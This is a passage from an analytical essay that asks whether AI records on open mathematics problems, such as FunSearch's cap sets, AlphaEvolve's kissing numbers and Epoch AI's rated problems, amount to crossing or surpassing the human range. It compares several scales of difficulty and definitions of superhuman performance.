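One of these guesses concerned a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of sets. Will Brian contributed it from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson. Like the cap set problem, it involves building larger objects that avoid a certain pattern. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records Brian's estimates that 5 to 10 mathematicians had made a serious attempt and that an expert would need one to three months. In the first half of 2026, two people got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three other models, including the slightly older GPT-5.2, never solved it.

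GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of four tries, which, taken literally, gives it a 50% time horizon of one to three months in mathematics. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon in software between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

But that reading is much too generous, because Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes this as the only problem in the collection that AI had solved at that point. Models with short horizons sometimes complete long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%, which makes *β* about 0.86. If the same curve held for much longer tasks, which nobody has tested, o3 would succeed on about 2% of tasks that take a person a month. A company that tried o3 on a hundred such problems could expect to announce two solutions, each apparently worth a month of expert work, even though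 the model's horizon is under two hours. Estimating a horizon from open problems therefore requires counting the failures as well as the solutions.

For the records of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, there is not even an advance guess of how long a person would need. The nearest thing to a measurement for FunSearch is that Naslund had a better bound within about eight months. That is calendar time, and he had worked on related constructions for years, so it is little evidence of how many hours he would have needed starting from scratch.

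### The age of the old record

Calculating how long a record stood requires no estimates, only the dates it was set and beaten. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm beat a record that was 56 years old, while FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 beat one that was about a year old.

These numbers indicate difficulty only if capable people kept trying for the whole period. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski report that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems that AI solved until the website made them popular again, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers. Both groups include problems that are decades old.

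A record's age also resets with every improvement, however small. If Tyrrell had not published in 2022, FunSearch would have beaten Edel's 19-year-old record by 0.0028, instead of beating Tyrrell's by 0.0022. Tyrrell's small improvement cut the record's age by 18 years but did little to change how hard it was for FunSearch to beat.

The rank of elliptic curves shows the same effect. After an 18-year wait, the record of 29 lasted two years and the record of 30 lasted three days. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem that asks for a new record counts as solved once someone first beats the existing record, and later records don't count as benchmark results. Epoch AI explains that a new record has usually received less attention than the one before it, so the significance of beating it is harder to judge.

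### Ratings by experts

Age and working time both depend on how hard people have tried, so one could instead ask mathematicians how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's contributors and a board of three mathematicians sort its open problems into four tiers by importance before anyone has solved them.

| Tier | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with serious work by at least two independent teams, but not a priority for any large research program | An elliptic curve of rank 30 |
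| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were of this quality | Certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | A typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial with the symmetry group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | A test for whether one crossing change can untie a knot |

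Epoch AI launched the full collection in July 2026 with 50 problems. Within weeks, AI had contributed to several solutions, including one in the third tier. In August, a team found a polynomial for M₂₃, the last of the 26 exceptional building blocks of symmetry without a known one. Epoch AI at first marked the problem as solved by humans, because a team member had said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, although the credits for that result named three people and Claude. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", which it now uses for the curve of rank 30. A problem's tier can therefore show how much a solution matters without showing how much AI contributed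 to it.

Ratings made in advance can also change after a problem is solved. Brian had rated his hypergraph problem moderately interesting and expected that a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal and raise new questions. When the solution came, he called it exciting and planned to write it up. But Epoch AI dropped the problem in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem fell below the minimum standard. That might be a fair correction, since the problem was only seven years old, but it would be easy to downgrade every problem that AI solves and so never find AI solving anything important. Epoch AI says it tried to guard against this by choosing the lower tier in doubtful cases.

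For a separate test, Bloom made a stricter selection of 68 from 652 unsolved Erdős problems. He chose those he found most interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a person he thought would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Erdős often offered prize money for his problems, with larger prizes for those he thought harder or more important. Bloom's list includes many of the problems with big prizes but omits some, so even these two experts disagree in places.

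Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each of which had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, to write a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The announcement also includes Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this quality by August 2026, far fewer than it had solved in total. A rating is useful here because it separates the few results that mathematicians had wanted from the many that nobody had been working on.

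The results might have been better without the requirement to write a proof in Lean, which can take much more work than the mathematics. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

AI systems now produce ratings as well. Leech and colleagues count 372 problems among the results OpenAI released in October 2026, out of about 4,000 its model tried. OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 as fully solved. By Leech and colleagues' count, the results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, on a list drawn up by AI. That list should be treated with caution, but sorting thousands of problems by hand would take mathematicians a long time.

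Leech and colleagues also grade the most striking results themselves, rating significance and originality separately. They describe the significance of the zeta function result as unprecedented, but for its originality they quote a verdict of "nothing much", followed by a question mark. According to the proof, its contribution is to make two existing methods work together. An important problem can evidently be solved with familiar methods, so rating the problem's importance does not measure the skill that went into solving it.

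Daniel Litt, a member of the board, writes in Epoch AI's commentary on the collection that "beat this record" problems can be judged only in retrospect, once people know whether the solution did something new or scaled up existing ideas and computing. Bloom adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until someone found a simple proof.

### Three records on every scale

The table applies all five scales to FunSearch's bound, the agents' improvement on AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement, and Claude's first elliptic curve record.

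| Scale | Growth constant, 2.2180 to 2.2202 | Kissing number in 11 dimensions, 593 to 604 | Elliptic curve rank, 29 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of earlier progress | 8 or 62 | At least 9 | 18 |
| Share of the remaining gap | 0.4% | 4% | None, without an upper bound |
| Human working time | Nobody timed it | Nobody timed it | Nobody timed it |
| Age of the old record | About 1 year | About 1 year | 2 years |
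| Expert rating in advance | None | None | Moderately interesting |

The nine-year figure for the kissing number depends on starting the trend in 2016, when the record was 582. The record rose by 11 balls between then and 2025, when AlphaEvolve reached 593, and the agents added another 11. If the 582 record was already old in 2016, the earlier pace was slower and the figure should be higher.

The order of the three records depends on the scale. FunSearch's bound comes first in years of progress if the trend starts in 2004, and last if it starts in 1994. The kissing arrangement closed ten times as large a share of its gap as FunSearch's bound did, but no such share can be calculated for the elliptic curve. The record that the curve beat was the oldest of the three by only a year, and the experts who rated the curve in advance put it in their lowest tier.

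All five scales leave out how many people had tried and how hard, so more decimal places would not remove these disagreements. Epoch AI asks its contributors how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt at each problem, and for the first 14 problems their estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. These are also guesses, but a mathematician in a small field probably knows who has worked on a problem better than how many years it will take to solve. Such an estimate for each record in the table would at least let readers distinguish a bound that dozens of people had failed to improve from one that only its last holder had looked at.

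## Whether a record counts as a crossing

A sceptic could argue that no record, however large, counts as a crossing. The argument below is a reconstruction, not any one person's published position.

1. A crossing needs people placed along a scale, from a beginner to the best human.
2. An open problem with a record keeps only the best value that anyone has reached.
3. So a record gives at most one date, the date when AI left the human range.
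4. Without a date of entry there is no traversal time, so a record is not a crossing.

### Passing the best human

The first premise follows from the definition of a crossing. But many people who read about an AI record just want to know whether the machine is now better than everyone. The usual word for that is "superhuman", which concerns only the top of the scale.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" system the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Showing that a system is at the 90th percentile requires testing many people, but beating the best person is enough to show that it outperforms everyone. So a record can support a "superhuman" rating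 on a problem where nobody could justify any of the percentile ratings.

Other definitions are less demanding. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022) calls an ability superhuman if a system does far better than a human expert, so one expert is enough for the comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes language researchers for often estimating the human baseline vaguely and then treating it as an established level to beat. Mathematical records have a different weakness as baselines. The old record of 496 points in eight dimensions is exact, but nobody knows how much effort went into it.

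AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, looks like the closest parallel to FunSearch. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But it also had many rivals in CASP, a regular blind test in which groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. CASP's *TS Analysis* ranks the 146 groups in the 2020 round by how far each scored above the average, summed over 92 pieces of protein. AlphaFold scored 244, the runner-up 92 and the group in the middle of the list 18. AlphaFold's lead over the runner-up was about twice the runner-up's lead over the middle group.

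Those rivals were teams with software, and none were real beginners. CASP's "human" groups get two weeks for most targets and can use the predictions of automatic servers, which have 72 hours, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* mentions that DeepMind entered AlphaFold as a human group. The ranking is still much better evidence than a record, because it shows how far ahead of a whole field AlphaFold was on the same targets.

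"Outperforms 100% of humans" is a claim about what people can do, but a record shows only what they have done and published. FunSearch's bound on the growth constant beat the published ones, but Naslund had a better bound within about eight months, so FunSearch hadn't exceeded what people could do. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level below superhuman, though each beat the best player of its day. They call their placements approximate and don't explain why they put these two systems there, but a narrow win over the best person evidently doesn't guarantee their top rating.

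In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI against a large sample of adults, with the 99th percentile as the highest mark. They note that requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A record is also a maximum, so the same problem is a reason to be careful about counting one as a crossing.

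### Values below the record

The second premise is only partly true, because mathematicians' older methods still give lower values. For cap sets in eight dimensions, they form a rough ladder:

| Points | How to get them |
|---|---|
| 256 | Take every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 |
| 400 | Pair Pellegrino's 20-point set from 1970 with itself |
| 448 | Pair the 112-point set with the four-point set |
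| 496 | The record before FunSearch |
| 512 | FunSearch |

Anyone who understands the definition of a cap set can find the 256 points, and a student who looks up the literature can get to 448. The human range on this problem therefore runs from roughly 256 to 496. Nobody knows where people would fall within that range, for example whether a typical mathematician who spent a week on the problem would stop at 400 or at 490.

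FunSearch starts from a function that returns 0 for every point, which produces exactly the 256-point set, and its best run ended at 512. It covered the whole range in one experiment, but the time this took is not a traversal time, because a single system was trying worse and better candidates. A traversal time measures how long engineers took to build better machines. Measuring it would require running successive models in the same search, with the same budget, to see which was the first to reach 400, 448 and 496. The problem would need to be a new variant, since the training data of recent models may include FunSearch's solution.

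### Setting people the same problem

Researchers could also create the missing distribution of people by giving many of them the same problem for a fixed time. Three earlier studies come close to this:

- Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong mathematics students and experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours for 23 hard problems.
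- *RE-Bench* (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on seven open-ended tasks in AI engineering. It found that 82% of the attempts scored above zero.
- *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* set one task, fitting a model of a protein to experimental data, to trained crystallographers, undergraduates, players of the computer game Foldit and automatic programs. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, which is a good reason to recruit beyond the obvious experts.

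Among record problems, the Zarankiewicz grids would be a good choice. No three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine of their intersections. A beginner can satisfy this rule by filling the first two rows and the first two columns with ones, because any three rows and three columns include a row and a column outside the first two, and the cell where they meet is empty. In an 11×21 grid this gives 60 ones, while the maximum is 116, so people's scores could differ widely.

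The experiment could go like this (the design and the numbers are only a suggestion):

1. Choose 20 grid sizes for which nobody has published a bound, and five with known answers as a check.
2. Recruit 200 people, from first-year students to specialists in combinatorics, and offer prizes.
3. Give everyone two days, the same computer and the same evaluator, but no AI.
4. Give AI systems the same time and a fixed number of runs, announced in advance, and include models from several earlier years.
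5. Let 20 of the people continue for a month.

The older models would help show when AI entered the human range, which live contests rarely do. The last step is included because people may gain more from extra time than AI does, as Epoch AI points out about its own competition. If a fifth of the entrants matched the AI's grids within two days, a record on such a grid would be well inside the human range. If nobody came close even after a month, the case that AI had left the range would be much stronger. The first two days of the experiment would take roughly 3,200 hours of people's time, about as much as the 804 entrants spent on the AtCoder contest that ALE-Agent won.

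The results of a two-day contest would apply only to problems where people mostly search within a known method, because no such contest would have produced Edel's method for cap sets.

### How firm the dates are

Under the third premise, a record dates only one event, the exit from the human range, and even that date can be too early or too late. It is too early if the old record was weak. AlphaEvolve reached 593 balls in the eleven-dimensional kissing problem, but Ganzhinov already expected the bound to go well beyond 600, so that result may still have been inside the human range. The date is too late if a capable system already existed but nobody had tried it on the problem.

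An exit can also be temporary, because people keep improving. Its date is firm only if the AI's lead is large compared with the steps in which people improve. In chess, the lead is now so large that no plausible improvement by people would close it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares the best program's rating in 2024, 3643, with the highest human rating ever, 2882, a gap that gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. FunSearch's lead on the growth constant was 0.0022, while people's gains since 1994 have ranged from 0.0006 to 0.015. Naslund soon ended that lead with a better bound.

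The final step of the argument, that a record gives no traversal time, holds for a record on its own. With some extra information, we can date part of the interval. For example, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates one stretch of the range in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program Loki played better than average in 1997, and another, Cepheus, was effectively unbeatable 18 years later, in 2015.

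For cap sets, such an estimate depends on which programs count. The simple program that finds 256 points in eight dimensions has to consider only 6,561 points, so a 1960s computer could easily have run it. AI Impacts counts any chess program, however simple, and found that the first complete one was probably already at beginner level. By the same rule, machines could have entered the human range for eight-dimensional cap sets about sixty years before FunSearch exceeded it. If only systems with language models count, they may have both entered and exceeded it in 2023.

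### A calculator, a prime and an endgame table

A record that is not a crossing might still count as passing the best human. But machines have outdone people at many things without anyone calling it a milestone in AI, so a useful definition of "passing the best human" should include FunSearch and exclude three much simpler cases.

A pocket calculator is the simplest case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues, however, classify calculators as "No AI", below the lowest level of performance. AI Impacts says it has not looked into arithmetic enough to add it to its list of crossings.

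The search for Mersenne primes is closer to mathematics. These are primes one less than a power of two, such as 31, which is 2⁵ − 1. Volunteers have pooled their computers to look for them since 1996, and in 2024 they found one with 41 million digits. The largest anyone has found by hand, 2¹²⁷ − 1, dates from 1876 and has 39 digits. The computers follow a fixed test. They start with 4 and repeatedly square the number, subtract 2 and keep the remainder after dividing by the candidate. For an odd prime *p*, the candidate 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when the result after *p* − 2 rounds is 0. For 31, the numbers are 4, 14, 8 and 0.

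A chess endgame table lists the outcome, with perfect play, of every position with only a few pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a winning position, queen against rook, against a computer defending with such a table, and at first failed to win.

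Here is how four possible readings treat these cases:

| Reading | FunSearch's 512 points | Calculator | Mersenne search | Endgame table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It beats every person's result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can be ranked, and AI's entry and exit dated | Not yet | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| It beats what a whole field could do | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People did not write the rule that produces the answer | Yes | No | No | No |

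The strict definition of a crossing leaves out FunSearch but could include the calculator and the endgame table, which is nearly the opposite of what one would want. Those two could count because people's skill at arithmetic and endgames varies a lot and is easy to test. An endgame table would have a traversal time of about zero, since it plays perfectly as soon as it is complete.

Only the last reading separates FunSearch from the other three. People wrote the full procedures for multiplying, testing whether a number is prime and working back from checkmate, and knew in advance that each would give the right answer. In FunSearch's case, no person wrote the priority function that produced the 512 points, and nobody knew beforehand that a search would find one.

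This reading conflicts with Morris and colleagues' principle of judging AI by its capabilities rather than its processes. However, their own table seems to need an exception to this principle. It lists calculators under "No AI" even though a calculator outperforms 100% of humans at its task, so the placement can only be due to how calculators work.

On this reading, if FunSearch counts, there is also a good case that a SAT solver passed the best unaided human on the growth constant in 2022, a year before FunSearch did. Tyrrell used the solver to find his list of 330 recipes instead of writing a rule for it, and that list was enough to beat Edel's bound even without his extension of the method.

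A test based on what people can learn from a record would not reliably exclude chess endgame tables. Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, says in *AI Finds A Way* that its solutions are "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" and that he learns something when he studies them. That does distinguish them from most lists. But chess players have learned from endgame tables too, for instance that two bishops usually beat a lone knight, which many experts had doubted.

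*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects measuring AI against people altogether. It argues that systems can surpass people through search or self-play without imitating them, and that they should be measured by how quickly they adapt to a new task. By that standard AlphaEvolve does well, since people can set it up for a new problem in a few hours, while an endgame table can't be adapted to anything. But the reason for studying the human range was to forecast when AI will do a given job better than people, and forecasters can't work that out from adaptation speed.

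### A whole field as the rival

A record is the best result of everyone who has tried, so beating one could also mean more than passing the best individual. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets this kind of standard for superintelligence, which it describes as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can.

Epoch AI's competition shows how much higher this bar can be. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but less than the best team (about 26%). Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the human score was 35%, which is higher than any single team's because different teams solved different problems.

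The field's best results can exceed any one person's only across many problems, since on a single construction problem the best value belongs to whoever found it. AlphaEvolve set records on 13 problems in geometry, analysis and combinatorics, and probably no single mathematician could have held the old records on all of them. It may therefore have passed every individual in breadth, even if specialists could have matched many of its results one at a time.

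The amount of human effort already spent on a problem matters as much as the principle. Beating what three people achieved in a few months is easier than beating an expert who has spent ten years on a problem. The unit distance conjecture is a much better example of a crossing, since mathematicians had written numerous papers about it over eighty years before an OpenAI model disproved it.

It is also hard to separate an AI's work from the field's. FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 relied on Edel and Tyrrell's method, so both the AI result and the human result it was compared with drew on the field's earlier work. It would be unfair to bar AI from building on earlier work, since people do the same, but a system that needs a field's best method has not shown that it could replace the field.

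The higher bar doesn't exclude calculators either. If all eight billion people on Earth each multiplied two ten-digit numbers every minute, they would do about 130 million multiplications a second, which is fewer than an ordinary phone can do.

### Records and the pace of general AI

FunSearch's first records came in 2023 and AlphaEvolve's in 2025. In 2026 general-purpose models disproved the unit distance conjecture and then proved a series of major theorems. This sequence doesn't establish that the records were an early sign of the proofs, or that we can use further records to judge how fast general AI is coming.

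Apart from the dates, there are two reasons to doubt that a record counts as a crossing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence because they are superhuman in only one domain, and the same reasoning would apply to a record. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in domains that have evaluators. This suits programs and proofs, but no program can score a large part of what people do.

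In its discussion of human intelligence, AI Impacts states that we can learn from an observation only as much as it could have surprised us. To use invented figures, suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave general models a 20% chance of proving major theorems within three years. Suppose also that records like FunSearch's had a 90% chance of appearing if the models were on course to do so, and a 70% chance if they weren't, because search with an evaluator can work either way. Seeing the records should then raise the forecast to only 24%. The records are weak evidence unless they would have been unlikely if general models had stalled.

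The history of computer mathematics suggests that a record can easily appear without a wave of proofs by general models soon after it. McCune's program settled the Robbins problem in the 1990s, a SAT solver settled a question about Pythagorean triples in 2016, and AlphaTensor improved matrix multiplication in 2022. No such wave followed the first two within three years. Anyone who picks FunSearch as the forerunner of later proofs by general models is therefore choosing it with hindsight.

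The methods also differ. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance result was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no software built around it to search through proof strategies. FunSearch depended on such software and did not benefit from a larger model, so its success was little evidence of how fast the largest models were improving.

Better language models probably helped both kinds of result, and a common cause can make one event follow another even if the first doesn't help to predict the second. AlphaEvolve's records are somewhat better evidence in this respect, because AlphaEvolve did benefit from stronger models.

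Some of the 2026 results are also on subjects similar to those of the records. The ten that OpenAI published in August include a much higher lower bound for Ramsey numbers with many colours and a construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had been an open question. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's comment that two earlier models, Sol and Fable, have since also proved that such groups exist, in ordinary chat sessions. That would mean models had this ability for some time before anyone noticed. But Sol and Fable may have had an easier task, since the people using them already knew that such groups exist.

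Experts who had followed the records did not foresee the proofs. Dean and Naibo studied FunSearch closely and still expected only gradual change in 2024. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) recalls that he and many others were predicting as late as 2024 that language models would not give mathematicians useful answers. When he began preparing a public lecture in May 2026, he still felt he needed slides to convince colleagues that the models could sometimes help with research. The records may have contained a warning that these experts missed, but it is hard to maintain that the warning was clear.

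Forecasters also can't work out a rate of progress from the published successes of 2026 if nobody knows how many problems the models failed on. Willison (2026) makes this complaint about OpenAI's ten results. Forecasters would learn more by giving successive general models the same open problem and counting every attempt. On Epoch AI's hypergraph problem, GPT-5.2 succeeded in none of four tries and GPT-5.4 in two of four. This is weak evidence of rapid progress from one model to the next, because if the two models were equally good and had two successes between them, both would be GPT-5.4's about one time in five.
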